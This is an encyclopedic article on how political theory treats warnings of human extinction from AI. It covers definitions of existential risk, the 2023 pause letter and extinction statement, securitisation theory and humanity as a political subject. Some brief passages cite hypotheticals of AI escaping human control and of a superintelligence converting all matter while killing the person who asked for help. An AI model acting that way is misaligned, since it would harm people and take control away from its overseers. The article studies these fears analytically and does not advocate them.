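# Political theory and the language of existential risk from AI

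## How human extinction from AI became a political question

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could end humanity or permanently cut off its future in some other way. For about twenty years, the idea was confined to a small literature in philosophy and computer science. It entered ordinary politics in 2023, when leading researchers and the heads of several large AI companies signed a public warning of extinction and senior politicians took up the phrase. Political theorists study that warning as a political act in itself. They ask what changes once people accept it, especially who then speaks for humanity and who decides on its behalf.

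### What the word "existential" covers

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the number of people at risk, from one person to all of humanity. Intensity is how badly the danger would harm each of them. People can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, while a terminal one kills or permanently cripples them. In this scheme, a stolen car is personal and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, and Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

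By 2013 Bostrom had changed the wording of his definition. The later version, as Hobson and Corry quote it in *Existential security* (2023), counts extinction only if it is "premature", and the potential at stake is now for "desirable future development". The word "desirable" brings in a value judgement. Bostrom had already conceded in 2002 that nobody can say whether some of the stunted futures on his list belong there without first knowing what is desirable.

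In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the most obvious way to destroy that potential, but Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form.

A permanent dictatorship shows how an existential catastrophe can happen without extinction. Suppose one government rules the whole planet, with surveillance so good that no revolt can ever succeed. Billions of people are alive and still having children, yet this is an existential catastrophe on all three definitions. Ord gave much the same example in an interview with Andy Fitch, calling it "a world in chains". It qualifies more because it is permanent than because it is cruel. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style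 Reich that lasts ten years as an endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover from it. He considered a stable world government existential even if it merely stopped technological progress for ever. His literary model for the second case was *Brave New World*, whose inhabitants are mostly content.

In plain words, then, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future possibilities. An extinction risk is narrower: it is the risk that no humans survive. The two terms are not synonyms, although newspapers and politicians often use them as if they were. (There is a wrinkle on the other side as well. Ord, in a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reproduces, explains that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the successors of *Homo sapiens*. If our species died out and left worthy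 descendants of another kind, he might not call that a catastrophe at all.)

Philosophers still disagree about the details of what counts as an existential catastrophe. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether to judge a catastrophe ex post, by how things turn out, or ex ante, by how far humanity's prospects fall at the time. If the dictatorship in the earlier example collapsed after three centuries through a fluke that nobody could have foreseen, its rise to power would count as an existential catastrophe ex ante but not ex post. Only the ex ante standard is usable for political decisions, since people who have to act cannot wait for the outcome, but it makes the existence of a catastrophe depend on somebody's estimate of the future.

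*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, gives these definitions a more hostile reading. It argues that Bostrom sets the threshold so high that slavery, the world wars and every genocide in history fall below it. It also argues that people who commit genocide try to remake the human condition permanently, which ought to count under Bostrom's own wording. Bostrom did write that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or minor, and a classification based on whether humanity can recover need not rank disasters by moral gravity. But he also wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst past disasters are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". That sentence does rank them, and the critics are right to treat the dispute as more than a matter of definition.

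The sentence reflects a view about the moral weight of the future that is now called longtermism. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or, in the strong form of the view, the dominant one. They start from a premise most people would accept, that a person's life does not count for less because it comes later. Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. Ten billion people, replaced once a century for a million years, make a hundred trillion people. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would therefore save, in expectation, a hundred million lives, and few projects aimed at the present can match that. Opponents question whether people who may never exist can have claims on us, and whether anyone can know that a policy shifts the odds by one in a million. The concern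 about extinction does not depend on this reasoning, which matters for politics. Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, and Bostrom himself treated the welfare of future generations as a further factor that multiplies the harm, by an amount that depends on how far one discounts the future. The case for counting a contented but stagnant world as a catastrophe depends much more heavily on the long future.

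### From the bomb to the one-sentence statement

People worried about the end of humanity long before they worried about AI. After the Second World War, Bertrand Russell, Günther Anders, John Herz and Lewis Mumford all wrote about whether civilisation would survive nuclear weapons, and Hobson and Corry trace the present debate back to them. According to *The Precipice*, the nuclear danger so dominated the period that philosophers spoke of "nuclear ethics" and needed no general term. Discussion of the subject declined after the Cold War ended.

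Bostrom's 2002 paper supplied the general term "existential risk", and AI was one item on its long list. He put a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than people) in fourth place among the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his illustration, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The paper's second AI scenario gets less attention and is more plainly political: a small group of people controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to found a repressive world government. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* records that Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in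 2005, in part to study such risks.

The subject reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, some months after the release of ChatGPT. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter does not use the word "extinction", but it refers to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signatories also wrote that decisions on such matters "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later put the number at 31,810.

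Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met leaders of the AI industry to discuss existential risk. Hobson and Corry cite a *Guardian* report of 25 May 2023 that his office had acknowledged such a risk for the first time. The British government had begun to use the language of existential risk before the most famous statement of that risk appeared.

That statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May. Its single sentence declares that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders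 did not, as the center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The stated purpose was to make the concern easier to voice and to make it common knowledge that many experts shared it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the atomic bomb.

Doubts about the signatories' motives arose the same day. Hundreds of business leaders and academics had signed the warning, many of them from the AI industry, and the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was a marketing ploy.

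The two texts of 2023 committed their signatories to different things, and this matters for all the politics that followed. The pause letter committed them to a measure, to who should carry it out, and to a fallback if those people refused. The statement committed them only to a priority, without specifying who should set it or what anyone might do in its name. Supporters of a world treaty can sign it, and so can people who want the companies to regulate themselves. This surely helped to gather such a mixed group of names, but it postponed the dispute over what should be done and who should decide.

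In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament, according to a literature review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its earlier letter with a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

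There is still no agreement on the underlying danger. In their 2026 review, Bareis and colleagues call the idea that AI might escape human control "highly contested". They found many bold claims with little support in the 81 peer-reviewed papers they examined, but they gathered those papers in September 2024 and so could not consider anything that later AI systems have done.

### The terms of the dispute

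Political theorists approach this history with a few concepts that have ordinary uses, and the ordinary uses are a good place to start.

A political subject is a person or group whom others treat as able to act, make claims or be represented in politics. Forty tenants who have each complained about the heating become a political subject, "the tenants", when they form an association and the landlord has to negotiate with it. The association then speaks even for tenants who disagree with it. The use of "humanity" in the extinction warnings raises the same issue on a much larger scale, since humanity has no association, no meetings and no way to dismiss a spokesman.

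Power and authority are easy to confuse because both get people to comply. A man who parks his lorry across a road has the power to stop traffic, while a police officer who closes the road has authority, a recognised right to decide for others. The head of an AI company has the power to train a more capable system. He may not have the authority to expose everyone else to the risk, and the remark about "unelected tech leaders" in the pause letter amounts to a denial that he does.

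Philosophers call an authority legitimate if its claim to authority is justified, while sociologists call it legitimate if people accept that claim as justified. A football referee who has secretly taken a bribe is legitimate only in the sociologist's sense, because the players accept his decisions but he has lost the right to make them. Similarly, an expert panel on AI could have wide public trust without a justified claim to rule on anyone's future, or it could have a justified claim that the public doesn't accept.

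Depoliticisation is the removal of a question from public contest by treating it as technical or necessary. A town council that wants to close a library can defend the choice and face an argument about what the town should pay for. If the council instead announces that the budget model leaves no alternative, it forestalls that argument. Such moves are not always objectionable, since few people want a vote on how much weight a bridge can bear. Critics object when the calculation depends on an unacknowledged choice between values. *Endgame Philosophy* makes a severe form of this objection to attempts to solve existential risk once and for all. The chapter argues that they would have the effect of "abolishing the political", because people will always disagree about how to live and a final solution would have to end that disagreement.

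### Three separate questions

Much of the debate over extinction from AI fails to separate whether the risk is real, what effects talking about it has, and who should decide about it. The first atomic bomb test helps to distinguish these questions. Before the test, some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as the first human-made existential risk. We now know that such a fire was physically impossible, but he argues that the risk existed because the people at the test had to act on what they knew at the time.

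The answer to the factual question turned out to be reassuring, but it does not show that a few people inside a secret military project had the right to take the chance for everyone on Earth. Even if the danger had been real, one could still have thought that elected governments should decide, or that nobody may run such a risk at all. Expertise bears on the factual question, as when an engineer tells a town that its bridge will fall, but the town still has to choose between a new bridge and a new school.

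Whether AI might cause human extinction, why people warn of it, and what effects their warnings have are separate questions. A company could have signed the 2023 statement for commercial advantage even if the danger is grave, so proof of that motive would not make extinction less likely. Even a mistaken warning may do some good if it leads governments to inspect systems that turn out to be dangerous in other ways.

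The three questions are related. If the risk were known to be zero, it could not justify emergency measures, and the higher and nearer the risk, the more intrusion people might reasonably accept. But even a very high estimate provides only a reason to act, and does not determine who may act, on whose behalf, or who can stop them if they get it wrong.

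## The view that extinction warnings are a security move

Securitisation theory is an attempt to explain how a warning, true or not, can change who holds power. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver and the British scholar Barry Buzan developed it around the end of the Cold War, with colleagues who became known as the Copenhagen School. They use "securitisation" to mean a process in which people present an issue as a threat to survival, others accept it as one, and measures outside normal politics then seem justified. Critics of existential risk have used the theory, as have some writers who want governments to act on that risk.

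### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver treated security as a speech act rather than a condition, which is how most people think of it. A speech act is an utterance that performs an action. Saying "I bet you five pounds", for example, makes a bet. On Wæver's account, an official who calls a development a security problem moves it into a special area and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to stop it.

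The claim is powerful because a danger to a state's existence has to come before everything else. A state that has lost its independence can no longer decide anything about schools or pensions. Wæver took his model from war, where a single test of strength settles all later questions, but he thought that economic and political dangers could follow the same pattern without military force.

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full scheme in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises. Suppose a minister tells parliament that a foreign company's purchase of the country's largest port endangers the nation's survival, and asks for the power to seize the port without going to court. The minister is the securitising actor, and parliament is the audience. The nation is the referent object, which he says faces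 destruction and deserves protection. The seizure is the extraordinary measure. By making the request, the minister has made only a securitising move. He has securitised the port once parliament accepts both the danger and the need for the measure. If parliament rejects his claim, the port remains a matter for competition law.

A security move does not depend on how dangerous the threat really is. As Critical Legal Thinking points out, far more people die on the roads each year than in terrorist attacks. Yet since 2001 governments have suspended civil rights and run large surveillance programmes because of terrorism, while most people take road deaths as a given.

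Wæver thought people were best off when the question of security never came up, so he did not regard more security as always better. He used "security" for a situation in which people see a threat and have an answer to it, and "insecurity" for one in which they see a threat and have no answer. He formed this view by studying Cold War Europe. The communist governments of the East treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the state, and used that danger as a pretext to act against anyone who wanted change. Western politicians who favoured détente tried to remove the pretext by accepting the existing regimes for the time being. They hoped this would make it possible to negotiate about human rights and contacts across the border. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!"

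Wæver gave the same advice about the environment, which is a closer parallel to AI. Security has traditionally been a contest between hostile wills, whereas polluters mostly do not intend the harm they cause. The word "security" also brings to mind the state and its central agencies, which are better suited to an invasion than to a problem spread over millions of households. It encourages people to look for culprits abroad and overlook their own part. It is also a conservative word, because it implies protecting whatever exists, deserving or not. Wæver did not deny that environmental damage was serious, but he leaned towards treating it as an economic matter, so that producers and consumers would have to count its costs. He used the term "desecuritisation" for moving an issue out of emergency mode and back to ordinary bargaining.

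### Schmitt on the exception

The theory has an awkward precursor in the work of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, by which he meant a danger so grave that ordinary law cannot deal with it. He argued that no statute can list such dangers in advance, so somebody has to judge both that one has arrived and what to do about it. For Schmitt, whoever makes that judgement and gets it obeyed is the real sovereign, however the constitution divides power.

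The Copenhagen School shares the structure of this argument. In both, a decision rather than a prior fact creates the emergency, and it frees whoever makes it from rules that bind everyone else. Wæver made the point in 1995 with a passage from Hobbes, who held that the ruler charged with keeping the peace must also judge what endangers it. But Schmitt thought a state needed someone with this power, while Wæver wanted to keep it within narrow limits. Critical Legal Thinking describes the school's theory as an "inverted and critical take" on Schmitt. The 1998 scheme also includes an audience that can reject the claim of an emergency, whereas Schmitt's sovereign does not have to persuade anyone.

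Applied to extinction from AI, Schmitt's argument concerns who gets to certify the danger rather than how large it is. If a government accepted that a certain kind of AI system threatened everyone's survival, someone would have to decide which systems were of that kind. Whoever decided would hold much of the power, even if the law that provided for the decision looked modest.

### The 2023 sentence, element by element

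In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement whose signatories said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The statement is a good test of the scheme because it is so short.

The securitising actors are the signatories. Wæver had in mind people who speak for a state and can use its police and army. Scientists and company directors can do neither, so they have to persuade someone who can. Some of them also build the systems they warn about, whereas state officials do not usually create the threats they name.

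The referent object is humanity, which the sentence does not name but "extinction" implies. The threat is "AI", which could mean a machine that escapes control, a terrorist who uses a machine to design a virus, or a hostile government with better machines than its rivals. There is no enemy, which by Wæver's reasoning about pollution should make this a poor candidate for security treatment. The parallel with pollution is imperfect because nobody thinks that carbon dioxide has aims, whereas some people who fear advanced AI fear that it will pursue aims opposed to ours. Signatories did not have to take a view on this.

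The signatories called only for a priority, not for an extraordinary measure. Only the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war hints at anything more. Governments closed schools and borders during a pandemic, and they have handled nuclear weapons through secrecy, inspections and threats of retaliation. The signatories did not say which of these precedents they had in mind, if any. They also did not name an audience, although "global" suggests that it includes everybody.

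Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless place the sentence among the full-strength cases, which present a threat to all humanity that calls for urgent action beyond conventional risk management. They rely largely on the nuclear comparison. This seems hasty, because the sentence uses the words "mitigating" and "risk", which they elsewhere associate with the milder kind of security talk, and it has no deadline. They put a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, in the milder class, although its signatories were more definite about time, writing of "existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The 2023 sentence is more safely described as an unfinished securitising move, because it includes a threat and something to protect but leaves other people to specify the enemy and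 the measure.

### Larger than a state, slower than a threat

In 1995 Wæver argued that the concept of security refers to the state, and that there was no tradition of thinking about security in any other terms. That view would have made it hard to treat humanity as a referent object. In 2009 he and Buzan widened the scheme to include macrosecuritisation, in which the referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. A macrosecuritisation also groups smaller security concerns together. During the Cold War, for example, a Western government could present a dock strike, a spy scandal and an election in a distant country as parts of a single struggle. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that Buzan and Wæver thought humanity was a less durable referent object than states and civilisations, perhaps because it lacks the clearly defined "other" that strengthens their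 sense of identity.

Olaf Corry proposed a different amendment in 2012. Much of what governments do about dangers such as climate change is neither emergency action nor quite politics as usual, and he called it riskification. Securitising an issue means repelling a direct threat, while riskifying it means governing the conditions that make harm possible. For example, police who believe an arsonist is at work in a town patrol the streets until they catch him, whereas a council worried about fire in general regulates wiring, building materials and the width of staircases.

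The fire code is much gentler than the manhunt, but it applies to every building rather than one suspect, and no arrest can end it. A risk without a visible enemy may therefore justify more restrictions than a threat does. When an enemy surrenders, people can ask for their liberties back, and the government has to find a new reason to refuse. The conditions that might allow an AI catastrophe have no clear limits. They could include specialised chips, published research, the training of engineers and the contents of private computers, and nobody can ever announce that the possibility of harm has gone.

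Whether this should worry anyone depends on which measures go with it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk to the language of threat because it leads to long-term regulation and needs no adversary, although they acknowledge that it can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves. A fire code is tolerable partly because inspectors work under ordinary law and a landlord can appeal. It would be harder to accept if inspectors indefinitely held, over everyone, the powers that police use against an armed gang. The worst combination is the broad reach of risk management with emergency powers, which is what Corry and Tom Hobson feared when they turned to existential risk.

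### Hobson and Corry's critique

Hobson and Corry wrote their 2023 article in response to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed that governments make humanity's survival an object of security policy. The criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Hobson then worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They complain that researchers on existential risk have mostly taken the concepts of risk and security for granted, treating risks as hard facts that are merely difficult to measure and security as a good that is attainable in principle. Hobson and Corry attribute this to the field's roots in a positivist tradition and its lack of contact with sociology.

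Hobson and Corry begin with humanity as the thing to protect. Speaking of one humanity with one interest in survival treats very different people as a single vulnerable population, though some have done far more than others to produce the dangers and some are far more exposed to them. People in power have also disagreed about who belongs to humanity, and have at times classed whole populations as "savages" who were part of nature. Hobson and Corry conclude that anyone who invokes humanity in this way helps to construct the group in whose name measures will be taken.

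Hobson and Corry's second objection is that writers on existential risk tend to treat risks the way security arguments used to treat threats, so that a distant and uncertain possibility seems as urgent as an attack in progress. Emergency measures can then apply to conditions that merely make a catastrophe possible. As an example, they cite Bostrom's argument that a sufficiently dangerous technology could require surveillance of the whole planet. They grant that treating risks as security matters may help people prepare for distant dangers, but they fear "a deeper and wider securitisation than anyone would originally have wished for".

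Hobson and Corry also doubt that the logic of national security holds at a planetary scale. Sears had assumed that this logic stays the same whatever is being protected, but they reply that it developed under particular historical conditions. Around 1940, governments, above all in the United States, began to replace ministries of war with institutions of national security, and the concept took shape amid the rivalries that followed. It includes the ideas of a sovereign who decides, reasons of state, and a division between us and them. Anyone who applies it to the planet may bring in the idea of a world state without meaning to.

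Hobson and Corry's main fear concerns who would act for humanity, since there is no world state to do it. Security talk gives whoever takes that role discretion over both the danger and the remedy, which they call "the Schmittian lesson". The people best placed to take the role already have armies, intelligence services and money. Existential security could therefore turn out to be "the practices of a global security elite", working through the existing hierarchy of states and presenting its own interests as everyone's.

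This is persuasive as a warning about where such talk can lead, but less so as a prediction. The article is a short commentary, the past violence it mentions has nothing to do with AI, and Bostrom's surveillance scheme is a philosopher's argument that no government has adopted in the form he described. Hobson and Corry do not claim otherwise. They credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to think about security and existential risk together, and with making explicit what others had left implied. They close by asking how security might have to change in an age of planetary hazards, and they leave open whether Sears's proposal could work.

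### Studies of AI policy texts

If extinction warnings work as a security move, official documents should contain traces of this. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for such traces in the United States. They selected twenty-five speech acts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and the New York Times). They marked passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

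Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found two kinds of security talk inside the American government. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for 20.32% of all codings and militarisation for 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for 3.34% and militarisation for 10.67%, with 696 references to China. The researchers explain the difference mainly by institutional mandate, and a body set up to think about national security will naturally write about rivals. They also suggest that the party in office may matter, but they had too few documents to tell. Two of the texts contained no security language of either kind.

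Most of the scientific organisations, by contrast, wrote about humanity as a whole. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was an exception among the independent experts. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) presents the United States as the defender of the free world against China.

Passages coded "catastrophic" overlapped with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". Passages coded "adversary" overlapped with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. In these documents, talk of catastrophe and talk of enemies mostly appeared alongside different themes, which counts against the idea that one leads straight to the other. The pattern fits better with Hobson and Corry's worry about risk, since they expected "control", although the counts don't show whether that control was a safety test or a police power.

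The study included government documents only if they dealt explicitly with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so it cannot show how much of AI policy is framed in security terms. Nor does it measure whether any audience was convinced. Both researchers work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research and might be expected to favour alarm, but their position is close to Wæver's, and they recommend moving AI into conventional policymaking over time. They note that requiring developers to report how they trained and tested an AI model needs no emergency, since makers of drugs and aircraft already follow similar rules. They think that a system in which the state registers, monitors and controls every AI model above a certain capability would probably need securitisation first. This distinction is hard to defend, given that states register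 and inspect every airliner under ordinary law.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They wanted to know what becomes of a shared alarm once different bureaucracies get hold of it. Their method was to move a window of fifteen words along each set of texts and record which terms fell inside it together. They scored each pair by

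NPMI(x, y) = log[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log P(x, y),

where P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means that two terms meet as often as chance would produce, and 1 means that they never appear apart.

In the European texts, the word most closely associated with "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.517. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383). In the Chinese texts, the word most closely associated with *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for three different objects: a product to certify, an engineered system to make reliable, and a part of the social order to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and doubt that further agreement on principles can overcome it.

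The European result looks solid, since "health" and "safety" share 715 windows, but the American result looks weak. "Robustness" appears in only fifteen windows, as many as a single use of the word would produce if the window advances one word at a time. "Finance", which the study places in the core of the American network, occurs only six times. The study also starts from the assumption that all three powers have already securitised AI, and neither "extinction" nor "existential" is among the leading terms in any of its tables. It gives some support to the view that local institutions reshape the alarm that reaches them, which makes a single planetary security regime look unlikely, but it cannot show that the alarm was about survival.

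### Can the theory recognise a justified alarm?

If two governments announced an approaching asteroid and asked for emergency powers, and one had seen an asteroid while the other had made it up, a securitisation theorist would describe both announcements in the same terms. The theory is deliberately limited to how people come to accept a threat, and doesn't address whether the threat exists. This limit becomes a fault only when someone uses the theory to suggest that a warning is unfounded simply because it raises alarm.

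Wæver's preference for normal politics is a judgement that he adds to the theory, and it fits some cases better than others. In Eastern Europe the regimes invoked security largely to protect themselves, so everyone else stood to gain when they invoked it less. His advice on the environment assumes damage that builds up gradually, so that taxes and prices have time to work and a government can correct a mistake the following year, which would be impossible after extinction. Wæver's case for ordinary bargaining would apply almost unchanged if the danger from AI were remote or slight, but bargaining might be too slow if the danger were near and large. On this point the critics' argument does depend on facts about AI, which the theory cannot supply. According to Critical Legal Thinking, some writers on climate change have made a similar complaint against the Copenhagen School, arguing that certain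 dangers are so dire that people ought to securitise them.

The theory's defenders reasonably answer that even when a danger is real, somebody still chooses to speak of survival and emergency. Vuori defends the original emphasis on speech acts partly because it keeps responsibility with the people who speak. A scientist who warned of extinction in good faith could still have to answer for the powers a government took in response, at least if he could have foreseen them.

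### Who has to be convinced?

The theory's other weakness is its treatment of the audience, which its supporters criticise as much as its opponents do. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". In the 1998 book, an issue is securitised only if an audience accepts it. Stritzel (2007) cites the school's definition of securitisation as a successful speech act that creates a shared understanding. According to the review article *‘Securitization’ revisited*, he finds two separate theories in it, one about the force of an utterance and one about a social process. On the 1995 version, a president's declaration would be enough to make AI a security problem, while the later version requires evidence that other people agreed.

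It is unclear what that evidence would be. By the 1998 book's standard, an argument need only gain "enough resonance" to make emergency measures possible. Some researchers have looked for a change of policy, but policies change by degrees. Others have looked for exceptional measures, but these are a poor guide. One study in the review found that ordinary legislation had created the airport zones where states hold people outside the normal protection of the law. According to the review, researchers have also mostly picked cases in which securitisation succeeded, which makes success look more common than it is. McDonald adds in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that the theory focuses too narrowly on dominant speakers and the moment when they intervene. The 2023 sentence followed two decades of books and papers on existential risk, and an analyst who looked only at the day it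 was published would miss most of what made it persuasive.

A security move also usually has more than one audience. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament that allowed the war to go ahead. The scholar Paul Roe uses this case to distinguish moral support from formal support. Anyone who claims that extinction warnings have securitised AI should therefore specify who accepted what, since the public might believe the warnings without any legislature granting new powers, or a legislature might grant sweeping powers to officials whom the public never believed.

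## Humanity as a political subject

The delegates who declared American independence in 1776 claimed to act in the name of "the good People of these Colonies". Nobody had consulted most of those people, who had been subjects of the British king in thirteen separate colonies. The declaration helped to make them the single people the delegates claimed to represent. It also excluded some inhabitants, most obviously the enslaved. Critics of existential framing think that scientists and company directors who warn of human extinction similarly help to create "humanity" as a collective with one interest in survival and someone to voice it. Hobson and Corry made this argument about humanity as an object of protection, and other theorists have asked what kind of collective it is.

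A warning can help create humanity only as a political subject, and only if people accept that role. *Homo sapiens* would exist even if nobody had a word for it, and an asteroid could kill everyone whether or not they thought of themselves as belonging together. The delegates who declared American independence in 1776 needed a war and a constitution before the people they spoke for existed in more than name.

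### Four meanings of the word

"Humanity" has at least four meanings in this debate. The first is a biological species, which survives as long as enough of its members can breed. If a plague killed all but a million people, the species would survive. The second is all living people, more than eight billion of them, for whom the same plague would be almost the worst thing possible.

In the third sense, humanity is a chain of generations that includes the dead and the unborn. Hecker's *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018) recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in which everybody becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, yet Scheffler thinks many pursuits would lose their point, because people depend more than they realise on others coming after them.

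In the fourth sense, humanity has a "potential" that posthumans might fulfil. Posthumans are beings descended from us, or made by us, with far greater capacities than ours. *Endgame Philosophy* describes how Bostrom's 2002 paper divided existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". Only a bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch people live on but never become posthuman, in a shriek they reach only a narrow version of that state, and in a whimper they reach it but lose things we value. Three of the four categories therefore depend on what happens to a posthuman future.

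Who is threatened depends on which humanity one has in mind:

| Event | Species | People now alive | Chain of generations | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plague leaves a million survivors, who rebuild | Survives | Nearly all die | Continues | Survives |
| Everyone becomes infertile | Ends | Nobody dies early | Ends | Lost, unless other beings carry it on |
| Technology stands still for ever, and life stays pleasant | Survives | Unharmed | Continues | Lost |
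| People die out peacefully after making worthy machine successors | Ends | Nobody dies early | Ends, unless the successors count as heirs | Perhaps fulfilled |

The third event, a pleasant standstill, is politically awkward. A woman who worries about her grandchildren has little reason to fear it, yet on Bostrom's definition it would be a catastrophe for humanity. Anyone who says "humanity is in danger" without specifying the meaning can gain her agreement because she fears for her family, and then use it to support a project she has never heard of. Cremer and Kemp, two scholars of existential risk, have complained that the field's definitions include commitments of this kind. The signatories of the 2023 statement avoided the difficulty by mentioning only extinction.

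### Who can be humanity's enemy?

In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), Carl Schmitt argued that a group becomes political by distinguishing its friends from its enemies, to the point of being ready to fight them. Humanity includes everyone, so it has no enemy, at least on this planet, and cannot wage war. Schmitt therefore distrusted any state that claimed to fight for humanity. In his view, such a state is fighting another state, and by claiming the word for itself, it casts its opponent out of humanity, as an outlaw against whom anything is allowed.

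Suppose a group of states agreed to stop training AI systems above a certain size because such systems might kill everyone, and one country refused. In an ordinary treaty dispute, the others would see that country as a rival with its own interests and bargain with it. If they claimed to speak for humanity, they could treat its government as a danger to the whole world and ignore its reasons. Bostrom came close to this position in 2002, when he argued that the usual prohibition on violating national sovereignty gives way to "the necessity to prevent the destruction of humankind" (quoted in Bell and Taillandier, *Cosmos-Politanism*, 2024).

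Schmitt was not neutral. He was a German nationalist who resented the victors of 1918, and in 1933 he joined the Nazi Party, which dehumanised people without appealing to humanity. His argument also fits a war for civilisation better than a campaign against extinction. One side can win a war for civilisation, but extinction would also kill everyone in the disobedient country. The other countries want to save its citizens too, which gives them at least one reason to go on treating those citizens as human. And if a machine with aims of its own turned against people, humanity would have the enemy that Schmitt said it lacked. But if the danger came from a reckless company or a terrorist with a laboratory, the enemy would be human and his warning would apply in full.

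Dipesh Chakrabarty, a historian of colonial India, had long criticised European claims to speak for all mankind. In *The Climate of History* (2009), he nevertheless argued that climate change forces historians to think about people as a species, because together they have become a force that alters the planet. People can experience being a miner or a Bengali, but they don't experience being a species, and only learn from biology that they belong to one. Chakrabarty therefore looked for a collective that could arise from a shared sense of catastrophe without requiring everyone to be fundamentally alike. He also remarked that the rich could not escape this crisis.

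Critics answered that the rich have many ways to escape the effects of global warming, and that a small part of humanity burned most of the fossil fuel. The first objection is weak when applied to extinction, which by definition nobody escapes. The second also applies to AI, since a few companies in a few countries build the most capable systems.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt had a similar thought about nuclear weapons. In a 1954 essay that Hecker discusses, she wrote that the possibility of total annihilation turns each individual into a "conscious member of the human race". But she also argued there that courage depends on a posterity that will remember it, so the danger that unites people may also weaken the courage they need to face it.

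A shared danger can create a common political subject without making its members the same. Ten villages below a cracked dam can set up a board to monitor it, even if some profited from building the dam and others would flood first. They can still argue about who should pay for repairs. The crack gives them a reason to have a board, but they have to decide for themselves who sits on it.

### Genocide and unequal danger

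Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who wrote *Calamity Theory*, object that Bostrom's threshold excludes genocide. In *Endgame Philosophy*, they support this objection with another of Arendt's arguments, that totalitarian ideologies aim to transform human nature itself and that the concentration camps were the laboratories for the attempt. If she was right, everyone has a stake in stopping a genocide, whichever group it targets.

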